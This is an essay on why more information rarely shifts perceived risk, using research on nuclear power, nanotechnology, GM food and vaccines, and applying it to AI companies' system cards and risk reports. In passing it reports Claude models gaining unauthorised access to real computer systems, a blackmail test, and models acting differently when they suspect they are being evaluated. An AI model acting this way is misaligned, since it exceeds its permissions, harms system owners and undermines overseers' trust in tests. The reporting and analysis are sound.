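# Why more information rarely changes risk perception, and what that means for AI companies' safety disclosures

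## What AI companies publish about safety, and what they hope it will do

Risk perception is a person's judgment of how likely and how bad a harm is, including the worry that goes with it. Psychologists have studied it for decades, often by asking people about nuclear power, genetically modified food, mobile phones or vaccines. Much of their work suggests that more facts about a technology do little to change how risky people think it is. AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which make the chatbots Claude and ChatGPT, now publish such facts with each new model, in a long technical report on how it behaved in safety tests. People disagree about whether these reports can change what the public thinks, and whether that would be a good thing.

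### Basic terms

A passenger may drive calmly to the airport and then grip the armrest at take-off, although mile for mile the drive is far more dangerous. Calibration is how closely perceived risk matches the best evidence. Better calibration is not the same as calm, because it would make this passenger less worried on the plane but more worried in the car.

The deficit model is the assumption that people fear a technology because they lack facts about it, so giving them facts will reduce their fear. A town council acts on this assumption when it responds to residents' protests against a phone mast by sending every household a leaflet of radiation measurements.

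Trust is the willingness to rely on a person or organisation without being able to check their conduct. Most drivers trust a mechanic this way when they pay for new brake pads and never check that they were fitted. Trustworthiness is deserving that trust, which here means that the mechanic actually fitted the new pads. People can trust a dishonest garage or distrust an honest one.

Studies of messages usually report an effect size, the difference a message makes in units of the ordinary spread between people. Suppose the residents near the mast rate their worry from 0 to 100, and the ratings have a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 20 points. If those who read the leaflet average 56 and those who did not average 60, the effect size is

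d = (60 − 56) / 20 = 0.2

By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Some studies report g, which is d corrected for small samples. A small effect amounts to little for any one person. If the ratings follow a bell curve and d is 0.2, a randomly chosen reader of the leaflet will be less worried than a randomly chosen non-reader about 56% of the time. The figure would be 50% if the leaflet had no effect, and it is 64% at d = 0.5.

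### Inside a system card

Safety disclosure covers anything an AI company publishes about the risks of its models and how it handles them. The best-known kind is the system card, a long technical report released with a new model that describes the model's abilities, safety tests and safeguards. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) traces the system card to the "model card", which researchers proposed as a short document to accompany a trained model. Samadi puts Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, at 124 pages.

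Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is about 210 pages long. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but only vetted users can use Mythos, which refuses less in biology and cybersecurity. The tests cover seven areas. Some assess whether the model could help people make chemical or biological weapons, or could take over the work of AI researchers, and others measure how well it can hack. Further tests check whether it refuses harmful requests, and how it behaves when it operates a computer by itself and encounters hostile instructions hidden in a web page. A long chapter on alignment covers tests for deception and for attempts to get around controls, and another chapter covers the model's possible welfare. The last forty pages or so compare its skill at coding, science and office work with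 that of other models.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, and testers usually report the result as a rate or a score. One evaluation in this card is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions about virology that include images. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, compared with 0.59 for the previous Mythos model and an average of 0.221 for human experts. The score alone is not enough to judge the risk, and Anthropic considered it alongside other evidence, including ratings from specialists who had tried to plan attacks with the model's help. No specialist rated it as equal to a world-leading expert, and one chemist gave it zero out of four. Anthropic concluded that the model may be able to give significant help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make a known weapon, but cannot replace the rare experts needed to make a new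 kind. After accounting for its safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous exchanges, the company judged the remaining risk of catastrophe in this area "low, but still not negligible". Readers who see only the model's score, which is more than twice the experts' average, will get a different impression from those who see only the verdict that the risk is low.

The card's most prominent verdict concerns alignment, the danger that the model acts against its developers' intentions with catastrophic results. Anthropic rated this risk "low rather than very low", citing greater uncertainty after its models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. The rating was still "low" three weeks later in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for another model, Claude Opus 5.5. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews these documents as they appear, tentatively accepted the same rating for the November successor,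 Mythos 5.2. But in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) rejected Anthropic's finding that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, and described the ratings in general as "a function of vibes".

Specialists do not always find the numbers clear either. By one measure in the November card, the model privately treated the situation as a test and let that shape what it did in 43% of the transcripts in one audit, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. In the post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) complained that the wording left the true prevalence "surprisingly unclear" and that the company offered almost no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

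OpenAI's cards are much shorter than Anthropic's, which Mowshowitz calls "giant doorstops" in *GPT 5.5*. Google DeepMind split its account of Gemini 3 Pro into a brief model card, a safety report and a supplement on methods. Samadi warns that the card may circulate without the evidence behind it.

### Frameworks, risk reports and web pages

A system card describes one model at one point in time. In a safety framework, a company sets rules in advance for which model abilities would require which protections. Examples include Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

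Anthropic's risk reports, published on a separate schedule, cover all its models together and argue for an overall level of risk. The misalignment chapter of its August *Risk Report* (2026) presents eight numbered claims, such as that expected harm from known misalignment is low, then lists ways the argument could be wrong. Each system card then records whether the new model changes that assessment. The public does not get the full text of the risk reports; in an earlier one, on a model called Mythos Preview, Anthropic blacked out passages that it thought would help people misuse the model or reveal commercial secrets.

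Companies publish web pages for readers who will open neither. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra summarises the launch in seven numbered points and links to the full card. Anthropic's Transparency Hub presents its technical assessments as "accessible highlights". Companies also publish reports on particular failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after being told they were in a simulation. The company searched about 481 million transcripts for other cases and found none as serious.

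### The stated reasons for publishing

The companies give brief reasons for publishing. In its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, which includes a test for "opportunistic blackmail", Anthropic said that it documents its results "to maintain transparency and enable continuous improvement of our safety processes". Accountability is another recurring reason. Anthropic (2025) called the review of its first trial risk report by METR, an independent evaluator, a pilot of "a potential future accountability process". (An independent evaluator is an outside body that tests a company's models or checks its safety claims and publishes its own findings.) Anthropic's current policy also requires safety plans with "public goals against which we will openly grade our progress", which the company expects to push its own staff. OpenAI gave a shorter explanation in *Path to Astra*, a page published in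 the weeks before that model's release, writing that it wanted "to provide an update" on its preparations.

Neither company says in these documents that it publishes them to make the public worry less, and their contents would be poorly suited to that purpose. OpenAI wrote in its seven-point summary that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability and was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August risk report revealed information, "some of it rather alarming", that Anthropic did not have to disclose.

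Still, the companies may have reasons for publishing beyond the ones they state. OpenAI uses four of its seven headings to say that the model it sells is safer or better behaved than the last. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans, found that 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI, and put the result under the heading "The trust deficit", which suggests it is not content with that figure. Admitting bad news may also be a way to earn trust. The companies seem to want people to find them credible, and would probably welcome a calmer public, but they have not said that calming the public is the purpose of their reports.

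The public is only one audience for these disclosures, and perhaps not the main one. Regulators are another, and Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework for California's AI transparency law and the EU's code of practice. Researchers such as those at METR compare the findings with their own. Business customers and investors mostly learn about the cards from other people's analyses. *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, by the advisory firm Futurum Group, tells corporate buyers how far the product on sale lags behind the strongest version and considers the effect on the market. Journalists read for news, and the August risk report reached many people as The Next Web's headline *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It is hard to write one document for all of these readers, and Samadi thinks it must also describe risk "without producing panic or false reassurance".

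### Four outcomes that people confuse

Talk of "public confidence" in AI runs together four things that a disclosure might change.

| Outcome | What a study would measure |
|---|---|
| Lower perceived risk | Whether people think harm from AI less likely or less serious, or feel less worried |
| Higher trust in the company | Whether people become more willing to rely on the company's word and judgment |
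| Better calibration | Whether people's estimates move towards the best evidence, up or down |
| Acceptance of the technology | Whether people use AI, or support its use and development |

Suppose someone reads that Anthropic has moved its risk verdict from "very low" to "low". The reader's perceived risk probably goes up, so researchers who measured only worry would count the disclosure as a failure. Trust could rise because the company volunteered bad news, or fall because it admitted it had been too confident. If the new verdict is closer to the truth, calibration has improved. The reader may also keep using Claude at work as before.

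A company that does not deserve trust may also win it. Its customers will then feel safer but judge the risk less accurately, like a driver who trusts a dishonest mechanic.

Calibration is also the hardest of the four to measure for AI. Researchers can compare people's fear of flying with accident records, but no such records exist for catastrophes caused by AI models. Well-informed readers also dispute the companies' verdicts, so nobody can say very precisely how worried a well-calibrated person would be. Calibration is easier to measure on narrower questions. For example, researchers could ask people how often a model complies with clearly harmful requests and compare their guesses with the measured rate, which was under 2% for Claude Opus 4 in Anthropic's tests.

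Acceptance may depend on things that safety tests don't measure. In Anthropic's survey, the most common fear was job loss, which worried 64% of respondents, and nearly half wanted no AI in their own work, even on the tasks where they rated it most capable. None of the seven areas in the September card measures the model's effect on employment. The card's chapter on professional work, where the model does well, might well make readers who fear job loss more worried.

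### Four views and three questions

Some researchers hold that fear of a technology does not come from missing facts, and they expect system cards to leave public worry roughly unchanged. Others reply that facts change minds a little if people take them in. A more pessimistic view is that safety messages raise alarm by drawing attention to a danger people had not been thinking about. Some critics reject reassurance as a goal and argue that disclosure should let outsiders check what the companies are doing, whatever its effect on public worry. These views differ on three questions. The first is whether a finding from nuclear power, genetically modified food, phone masts and vaccines holds for AI, which hundreds of millions of people use and can judge partly for themselves. The second is how much the effect of disclosure depends on who publishes the information and whether people trust them.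 The third is how much it depends on the form of the information, since the same test result can appear as a score on page 22 of a technical report or as a single plain comparison.

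## The view that fear of a technology does not come from missing facts

Few people could explain how a nuclear reactor works, and many are afraid of reactors. Researchers who hold this view doubt that the lack of knowledge explains the fear. In their account, people fear a technology because of the feelings it arouses and the values it seems to threaten, and safety figures change neither. Paul Slovic, an American psychologist who did much to establish the view, argued in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* (1999) that scientists' own judgments of risk also draw on emotion and values. He concluded that teaching people more science, though worthwhile, is "not central to risk controversies".

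### Reassurance at the nuclear hearings

For about two decades, the people in charge of American nuclear power acted on the deficit model. Thomas Wellock of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission described this history at a workshop, as reported in the National Academies' *The Nuclear Industry's Record of Public Engagement* (2022). In the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for both promoting reactors and keeping them safe. It ran publicity campaigns about how reactor designs prevented most accidents and contained the rest. Public hearings on new reactors were rare because no law required them. Then the Commission issued a construction permit for Fermi 1, a reactor near Detroit, even though critics had attacked its design. After the outcry, it opened more of the licensing process to the public. The industry and its political allies welcomed the hearings because they believed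 more information could only reassure people.

In the mid-1960s, however, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards concluded that larger plants could release radioactivity past their containment if the core melted. The Commission had to admit that a disaster was possible, however unlikely. Critics seized on the admission, and public trust fell. In the 1970s officials cited statistics that put the risk of nuclear power far below that of accepted activities such as air travel. These did not win over the public either, and the study behind them later turned out to have problems in its method. Wellock said that the public had often felt muzzled at the licensing hearings, while the industry had felt forced to debate technical questions with unqualified outsiders.

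The officials were wrong about what the hearings would do, but facts may still have mattered. The most important fact to come out in the 1960s was that containment might fail, and people who became more worried when they heard it were arguably judging the risk more accurately than before. The statistics came from officials who had spent years promoting reactors. M. V. Ramana of the University of British Columbia argued at the same workshop that industry and governments had oversold nuclear safety throughout its history. Because there is only one history to study, nobody can separate the effect of the message from that of the messenger or of accidents such as Three Mile Island in 1979.

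### Dread and the unknown

In the late 1970s Slovic and colleagues studied what people mean when they call something risky, using a method called the psychometric paradigm. Volunteers rate the overall risk of a long list of hazards, such as swimming, pesticides and nuclear power. They then score each hazard on qualities such as whether people take the risk voluntarily, how well science understands it, and whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers. The researchers average the scores for each hazard and look for qualities that go together. For example, hazards that people call uncontrollable are usually also the ones they call catastrophic, so one number can represent both qualities. With this procedure, known as factor analysis, the team reduced more than 50,000 ratings to two main factors.

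One factor is dread, which covers the feeling itself, lack of control, the potential for catastrophe, deadly consequences, danger to future generations, and an unfair split between those who bear the risk and those who benefit. The other is unknown risk, which covers harms that are invisible, new, delayed, or not yet understood by scientists. Handguns scored high on dread and, because everybody knows what they do, low on unknown risk. Microwave ovens, still new at the time, scored low on dread and high on unknown risk, and nuclear power scored high on both. The more dread a hazard aroused, the riskier people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

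*Perception of Risk*, Slovic's 1987 review, includes a famous comparison of how lay people and experts ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and a group of college students both put nuclear power first. A group of experts, whose rankings followed expected deaths per year quite closely, put it 20th. Yet when asked to estimate deaths in an average year, both lay groups gave nuclear power the lowest number of anything on the list. They believed that it killed very few people in an average year and feared it anyway, partly because they could imagine a far deadlier one.

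This is probably the best single piece of evidence for the view, because people already thought the death rate was low, and a leaflet saying so would have told them nothing new. Anita Makri, in an opinion piece for the magazine Undark, recalls that experts of the time still called the public's stance on nuclear power "irrational" and even "insane". Makri also writes that "no amount of education would easily change anyone's mind" about it. That goes further than the ratings can support, because Slovic and colleagues measured what people thought and did not try to educate them.

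The groups in the famous comparison were small, with 40 League members, 30 students and 15 experts, although another round of ratings in 1987 gave similar results. More seriously, the researchers averaged the ratings before looking for patterns, which removed the disagreements between people. Dread may predict very well which hazards a group fears most, but rather badly which of its members are afraid.

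### One feeling behind two judgments

Slovic's group proposed that people judge both the risk and the benefit of a technology from their general good or bad feeling about it, which psychologists call affect. On hearing the words "nuclear power", for example, they would consult that feeling rather than score the hazard on a dozen qualities. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) named this shortcut in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*.

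The idea would explain why people tend to see riskier activities as less beneficial. Most people consider vaccines and X-rays very useful and fairly safe, but see food additives as risky and not much use. In reality, risk and benefit should, if anything, rise together, because people tend to ban activities that are both dangerous and useless.

If feeling is a shortcut, people in a hurry should rely on it more. Finucane and colleagues asked 54 psychology students in Western Australia to rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, including cars and chemical plants, and gave about half of them roughly five seconds per rating. The average correlation between a student's risk and benefit ratings was −0.45 in the hurried group and −0.33 in the other, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. With so few students, the difference was borderline statistically significant. When the researchers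 first averaged the hurried group's ratings for each item, the correlation was −0.69, so group averages can make the link look much stronger than it is in a typical student.

Their other experiment is closer to what a company does when it publishes information. At the University of Oregon, 213 students rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short text about each, and rated them again. Each student read texts of only one kind, which described the risk as high, the risk as low, the benefit as high or the benefit as low. The high-benefit text on nuclear power, for instance, presented its not needing imported oil as an advantage and did not mention safety. If people judged risk and benefit separately, a text about one should not have changed their ratings of the other.

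In ten of the twelve combinations of text and technology, the judgment that the text did not address moved in the direction that the affect heuristic implies. Students who read that nuclear power had a good safety record lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale, and also raised their average rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02. Individual students varied, though. Across all the texts, they changed the judgment that the text was about in the intended direction only half the time. A third of the time they did not change it, and in 16% of cases they moved it the opposite way. For nuclear power, they changed it in the intended direction 45% of the time.

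In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) repeated this experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain and a better statistical method. Texts about high benefits lowered judged risk by 0.62 points out of ten, and texts about low risk raised judged benefit by 0.74. Texts about low benefits did not raise judged risk, although they should have if feeling drives both judgments. Efendic and colleagues also pointed out that neither team had shown feeling to be the cause, since people may simply take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good".

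The link between the two judgments is real, but its cause is uncertain, and the experiments count against the idea that information does nothing. In the replication, people's ratings of a risk or benefit differed by about 2.6 points depending on whether they had read that it was high or low, which is a big difference for a paragraph of reading. People who believe that fear of a technology does not come from missing facts can answer that the texts were one-sided and vivid (the high-risk one called plutonium "a deadly element" and brought up Chernobyl) and that participants gave their ratings straight after reading. Even so, this research supports a narrower claim than theirs. Facts can change perceived risk when they change how people feel about a technology, even if those facts are not about safety.

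### Values and polarisation

People form such feelings on very little knowledge. In *Affect, Values, and Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, Slovic and other colleagues noted that Americans who knew almost nothing about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms, readily said whether its risks outweighed its benefits. Kahan wanted to know what would happen to these opinions as people learned more.

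People who are familiar with nanotechnology fear it less, probably because they have an outlook that makes them both relaxed about risk in general and curious about new technology. In one survey, 81% of people who were familiar with nanotechnology thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47% of those who were not. Many commentators concluded from such polls that the public would grow calmer as it became better informed. But Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008), in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, found that people who were familiar with nanotechnology were also less worried about mad cow disease, private gun ownership, pornography and gay marriage. Learning about nanotechnology is very unlikely to have caused those differences.

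Kahan calls the influence of such outlooks cultural cognition, the tendency to fit one's factual beliefs about a risk to one's values. The theory places people on two scales. One runs from individualists, who want people and markets left alone, to communitarians, who put the needs of the group first. The other runs from hierarchists, who are comfortable with rank and authority, to egalitarians, who are not. A hierarchical individualist has a motive to dismiss claims that a technology is dangerous, because accepting them would justify restrictions on business and cast doubt on the people in charge. An egalitarian communitarian, who already suspects industry of selfishness, has a motive to believe such claims.

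To test this, Kahan and colleagues surveyed 1,862 American adults in December 2006. About 1,500 read only a short definition of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read one paragraph on its benefits, such as stain-resistant clothing and better medical treatments, and one on its possible risks, such as harm from breathing in the particles. Everyone then rated the balance of risk and benefit on a four-point scale, where a higher score meant more benefit. The average was 2.66 without the added information and 2.65 with it. Among hierarchical individualists, however, the average was 2.65 without the information and 2.81 with it, while among egalitarian communitarians it was 2.73 without and 2.57 with. The two groups' views were therefore further apart among people who had read the same balanced text than among those who had not. The final version of the study was published as *Cultural cognition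 of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009).

The shifts were small, at 0.16 points in each direction, and the 350 informed readers averaged fewer than 90 for each of the four combinations of values. It is more troubling for the theory that Kahan and colleagues had warned nanotechnology could cause the same alarm and division as nuclear power, and it did not. Kahan later reported in *On the Sources of Ordinary Science Knowledge and Extraordinary Science Ignorance* that some 2,000 consumer products used nanotechnology and that the American public remained calm and undivided, although activists had tried for over a decade to stir up alarm.

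Kahan's best-known study on the subject concerns climate change, where the division is real. In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks*, from 2012, Kahan and colleagues tested 1,540 American adults on basic science and on reasoning with numbers, then asked how serious a risk climate change posed. People with higher scores were very slightly less worried, with a correlation of −0.05 for science literacy and −0.09 for numeracy, whereas the deficit model implies that they would be more worried. The averages again combined opposite trends: higher scores went with a little more worry among egalitarian communitarians and less worry among hierarchical individualists. The gap between the two groups was therefore widest among the people best equipped to understand the evidence.

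Kahan argues that an ordinary person's opinion on climate change has no effect on the climate but considerably affects their standing among friends and colleagues, so clever people use their reasoning skills to defend their side's position. That may be right, but the survey cannot establish it, because it did not change participants' mathematical ability. People who are good with numbers may also read more, mostly from sources their own side trusts, which would produce the same pattern without any special motive to protect a group.

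In *On the Sources*, Kahan later criticised researchers for studying only the topics people fight over. In a national sample of 1,800 Americans in 2014, political outlook correlated strongly with perceived risk for global warming, private guns and fracking (between −0.50 and −0.65). For six other topics, including nanotechnology, phone radiation and genetically modified food, the correlation was between −0.11 and 0.04. Cultural cognition therefore describes an exceptional condition that affects some technologies, and does not explain why a person fears a phone mast.

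The topics that people are calm about also support the wider view. About half of Americans believe or guess that atoms are smaller than electrons, and the word "radiation" makes many of them uneasy, yet they do not panic about medical X-rays. Over three quarters say they know little or nothing about nanotechnology, and they are not afraid of it either. If missing facts caused fear, people would be afraid of almost everything. Kahan thinks that people seldom need to understand the science itself because they are good at recognising whom to believe, mostly by watching what others around them do.

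### What people know, and what they do when someone tells them

Researchers have also tested the deficit model more directly, by checking whether people who know more science think better of it. The largest such exercise is *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures*, a 2008 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) in which Nick Allum and colleagues combined 193 national surveys from 40 countries. After they allowed for differences such as age and education, the correlation between knowledge of scientific facts and a favourable attitude to science was about 0.08. To find the share of variance that this explains, one squares it:

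0.08² = 0.0064, or about 0.6%

A correlation of 0.08 means that scores on a science quiz account for less than 1% of the variation in people's attitudes. That percentage makes the relationship look slightly weaker than it is. By the usual conversion, the correlation corresponds to a d of about 0.16, not far below the 0.2 conventionally called a small effect. The surveys mostly asked about textbook science and attitudes to science in general, so they are only weak evidence about whether a fact about a particular technology's safety would change how risky people think it is. They are also correlational, and people who like science may learn more of it, in which case teaching it could have an even smaller effect than 0.08 suggests.

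Research on nanotechnology has produced similar findings. *Current research on public perceptions of nanotechnology* (Besley, 2010) reviewed the surveys and found that trust and general attitudes to science were among the more consistent predictors of opinion. Besley conceded that the deficit model is hard to dismiss altogether, because knowledge and approval are sometimes correlated. In one experiment in the review, a few paragraphs of basic information led some people who had no opinion to decide that the benefits outweighed the risks. They were mostly men, Republicans and people with more than a high-school education, which fits Kahan's theory fairly well, but the information still affected their views.

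Trials of real persuasive messages come closer to a company's situation. *The Biotechnology Communication Paradox*, a 2003 paper by Joachim Scholderer and Lynn Frewer, tested several ways of informing 1,655 consumers in Denmark, Germany, Italy and Britain about genetically modified food. None of the messages improved attitudes, and people who read them became less likely than the control group to choose the modified products. People who saw only a labelled product showed no such drop. Scholderer and Frewer concluded that the material had reminded people of the opinions they already held, which in Europe at that time were mostly negative. Shoppers also gave up nothing by refusing modified food, since an ordinary version stood on the same shelf, so even a small doubt was enough to change their choice.

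*Effective Messages in Vaccine Promotion*, a 2014 trial by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues, is the study people cite most often against the deficit model. The team randomly assigned 1,759 American parents to read one of four messages about the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella, or an unrelated text. One message corrected the false claim that the vaccine causes autism. Another described the dangers of the diseases, a third showed photographs of sick children, and the fourth gave a mother's account of a baby who nearly died of measles. None of them made parents more willing to vaccinate a future child.

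Parents who read the correction were less likely to believe that vaccines cause autism. But among parents who had been most hostile to vaccines, the share who said they would probably vaccinate another child fell from 70% to 45%. They seem to have accepted the fact and then found other reasons to object. Later researchers have found such reversals to be rare, and this one occurred in a small part of the sample, so the safer conclusion is that the correction changed beliefs but did not improve intentions to vaccinate.

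The trial is good evidence that no message worked well, but only weak evidence that none had any effect. Five groups of about 350 parents each are enough to detect a moderate effect but not a very small one. If a message had raised willingness by d = 0.1, a trial of this size would have missed it about three times out of four.

### What to expect from a system card

People who hold this view would expect the average reader of a system card to finish it about as worried as before, mainly because the card describes how likely a harm is, while dread depends on other things. Anthropic's rating of catastrophic misalignment as "low" may well be correct, and readers may even believe it, as the League members believed that reactors killed few people in an ordinary year. But neither that rating nor a model's score on a virology test changes the fact that the harm is new, potentially catastrophic,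 poorly understood even by specialists, and imposed on people who never agreed to it.

If people infer risk from a general feeling, as the affect heuristic holds, then the last forty pages of Anthropic's September card, on how well the model codes and does office work, could lower perceived risk more than the long chapter on alignment. The 0.62-point drop that Efendic and colleagues measured came from texts about usefulness alone. However, those texts described benefits to society, such as a steady supply of electricity. An accountant who reads that a model is now very good at accounting may not see that as a benefit.

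If opinion on AI were to split along cultural lines, an unchanged average could also hide two groups moving in opposite directions. A reader who thinks well of business might be impressed that Anthropic, in its report on the cases in which its models broke into real computer systems, searched so widely for further cases. One who suspects large companies of recklessness would see the same report as an admission of it. A survey that reported only the average would show no effect, even though the report had affected nearly everyone who read it. To detect the split, researchers would have to record people's values beforehand and compare the groups, as Kahan did. The evidence from nanotechnology and phone radiation suggests, though, that opinion on most technologies never divides this way.

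These predictions come from studies of other hazards, and the experiments among them mostly used a paragraph or two of text in a single session. Slovic and Kahan explain why facts should matter less than other things, but neither predicts how much less. If a system card lowered worry by d = 0.1, supporters of this view could call the effect negligible, while critics could cite it as proof that facts work.

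## The view that facts do change minds, a little

Researchers who hold this view accept much of the evidence against the deficit model, including the failed vaccine messages and the weak link between knowing science and liking it. But they disagree with the conclusion many people have drawn from it, that information does not work. In their experiments, people who read a fact usually shift their beliefs slightly towards it, whatever they believed before, and then partly shift back over the following weeks.

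### Telling people what scientists agree on

Some of the best evidence comes from experiments that test a simple message, such as that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. After giving volunteers the message, researchers ask them how many scientists they think agree and what they believe themselves. In *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science*, Moniek Buijzen and colleagues (2022) pooled 43 of these experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. They preregistered the meta-analysis, committing to a plan in advance so that they could not later pick the method that gave the most flattering answer. A single message raised people's estimate of the agreement among scientists by g = 0.55, but it raised their own belief in the facts by only g = 0.12.

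To see what 0.12 means, imagine 100 people in a row, ordered by how firmly they believe that genetically modified food is safe to eat. Fifty of them stand above the midpoint. If beliefs follow a bell curve and a message moves everyone up by 0.12 standard deviations, the share above the old midpoint becomes

Φ(0.12) ≈ 0.55

where Φ is the function that turns a distance along the bell curve into a share of people. About 55 of the 100 readers are now above the line, five more than before. For the estimate of what scientists think, Φ(0.55) is about 0.71, so 21 more people cross. People learn what scientists think far more readily than they come to agree with them.

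The effects were very similar for climate change and genetically modified food, but there were too few vaccine experiments to draw a conclusion about vaccines. Accepting the scientists' view gives people more reason to worry about the climate and less reason to worry about modified food. The messages therefore seem to bring beliefs slightly closer to the evidence, and to reassure people only when the evidence is reassuring.

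Some people may not see why agreement among scientists should count as evidence. In *Boosting Understanding and Identification of Scientific Consensus*, van Stekelenburg, Schaap and colleagues (2021) studied more than 1,500 American adults who held false beliefs. They taught participants the value of scientific consensus and how to recognise it, then gave them a news article that reported one. For genetically modified food, this corrected more false beliefs than the consensus message alone, but it may not work for climate change.

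Agreement among ordinary people seems to carry much less weight. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, a 2025 study in several countries, found that telling participants what their fellow citizens thought about the climate barely changed their other beliefs or what they were willing to do. In a small follow-up in Brazil, the message raised estimates of public agreement by 10.8 percentage points, so participants had taken in the information. But people may reasonably doubt that their neighbours' opinions are good evidence about the climate.

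Outside the laboratory, people also hear opposing claims. In the first experiment of *The gateway (mis)belief model* (2025), participants who read only a consensus message estimated agreement among climate scientists at 89.6%, while those who also read misinformation afterwards estimated it at 82.7%.

### How corrections came to look useless

Correcting misinformation is harder, because people must give up something they already believe. A 2023 meta-analysis by Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín of the University of Pennsylvania reported that attempts to debunk misinformation about science were "on average, not successful". After they fixed some coding errors, the average effect was d = 0.11, which could easily be due to chance.

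Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, a post on the research-methods blog Data Colada, showed where that low figure came from. Suppose people read fake evidence that eating ants cures COVID, and their belief in the cure rises by 40 points on a 100-point scale. They then read a correction that lowers their belief by 20 points, leaving 20 points of false belief. Chan and Albarracín treated what a correction removed as a positive effect and what it left as a negative one, then averaged the two, so a correction that removed half of a false belief could count as zero. Simmons separated the two and found that corrections had reduced false beliefs by d = 0.48 and left d = 0.39 in place.

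Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) made the same criticism formally in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*. They estimated that 35% of the papers citing the meta-analysis had used it as evidence that corrections have little or no effect. Chan and Albarracín (2025) replied that they "never suggested that corrections had no effect", and that only 6 of the 52 papers had made that mistake. They define debunking a claim as getting rid of it, so a correction that removes half of a false belief has not debunked it. They estimated, using a slightly different statistical model, that corrections reduce false beliefs by d = 0.39.

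Even that figure is probably too high. Chan and Albarracín found signs that researchers tend not to publish studies in which a correction failed. Participants had also often read the false claim only minutes before the correction, and a belief held for years may be harder to change. Simmons advises against citing any of these averages because they combine such different experiments.

Corrections work least well on politically polarised subjects. They work better when they explain in detail why a claim is false instead of simply denying it, and when the audience already knows something about the subject.

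### Whether opposing groups move apart

Wood and Porter (2017), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, found no case in which a correction backfired and made people believe the false claim more strongly. Brendan Nyhan, who later ran the vaccine trial, and Jason Reifler had warned of this effect in 2010. Wood and Porter tested for it with more than 10,100 people and 52 issues, including polarised issues on which backfire should be most likely. They showed participants misleading statements by American politicians of both parties, along with corrections. According to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections produced a statistically significant move towards the facts on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives.

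Nyhan's vaccine trial fits this view better than it may seem. The parents most hostile to vaccines became less willing to vaccinate, but that decision may rest on many beliefs besides the one corrected.

In *Persuasion in Parallel*, the political scientist Alexander Coppock (2022) makes the broadest case against backfire. He argues that groups who disagree respond to the same information in the same direction and by similar small amounts, and that backfire is "rare to nonexistent". In one experiment, Coppock and colleagues asked some people to read a newspaper article in which the Republican senator Rand Paul proposed a flat income tax of 14.5%. Everyone, including a control group that read nothing, then rated a flat tax from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly favour). In a sample of 860 people from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, the article raised support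 by 1.13 points among Republicans and 0.54 among Democrats. In a sample of 518 policy professionals, such as congressional staff and journalists, the figures were 0.52 and 0.29.

Both parties moved towards the article's position in both samples, but "parallel" overstates how similar the shifts were. On Mechanical Turk, Republicans moved twice as far as Democrats. They had also liked the flat tax more to begin with, so the article left the parties about 0.6 points further apart. Even equal shifts would have left them disagreeing as much as before. Coppock claims that the other side can be persuaded a little, not that facts produce agreement.

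These effects were larger than usual. Coppock puts the typical effect of an article, an advertisement or a summary of a scientific finding at about five percentage points, or a tenth of a standard deviation. Effects are occasionally much larger. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) describes an experiment on 871 Republicans just before the 2024 vote. Among those given accurate information about American elections, belief in the integrity of elections rose by 0.6 to 0.8 standard deviations.

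Coppock makes an exception for group cues, which are messages about who supports a position. If Americans learn that Republicans in Congress back a bill, Republicans usually like it more and Democrats like it less. This may explain part of what Kahan calls cultural cognition, a theory that Coppock thinks wrongly predicts backfire. Kahan's readers did disagree more after reading about nanotechnology, but their text had one paragraph on benefits and another on risks. Each group could have moved towards the paragraph it found more convincing without rejecting anything in the other.

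People can also dislike a message and still learn from it. *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives* (Rode, Dent and Ditto, 2022) combined 20 experiments with 19,200 participants. Reactance is the irritation people feel when they think someone is pushing them. The messages may well irritate conservatives, but the pooled data gave no evidence that they backfire.

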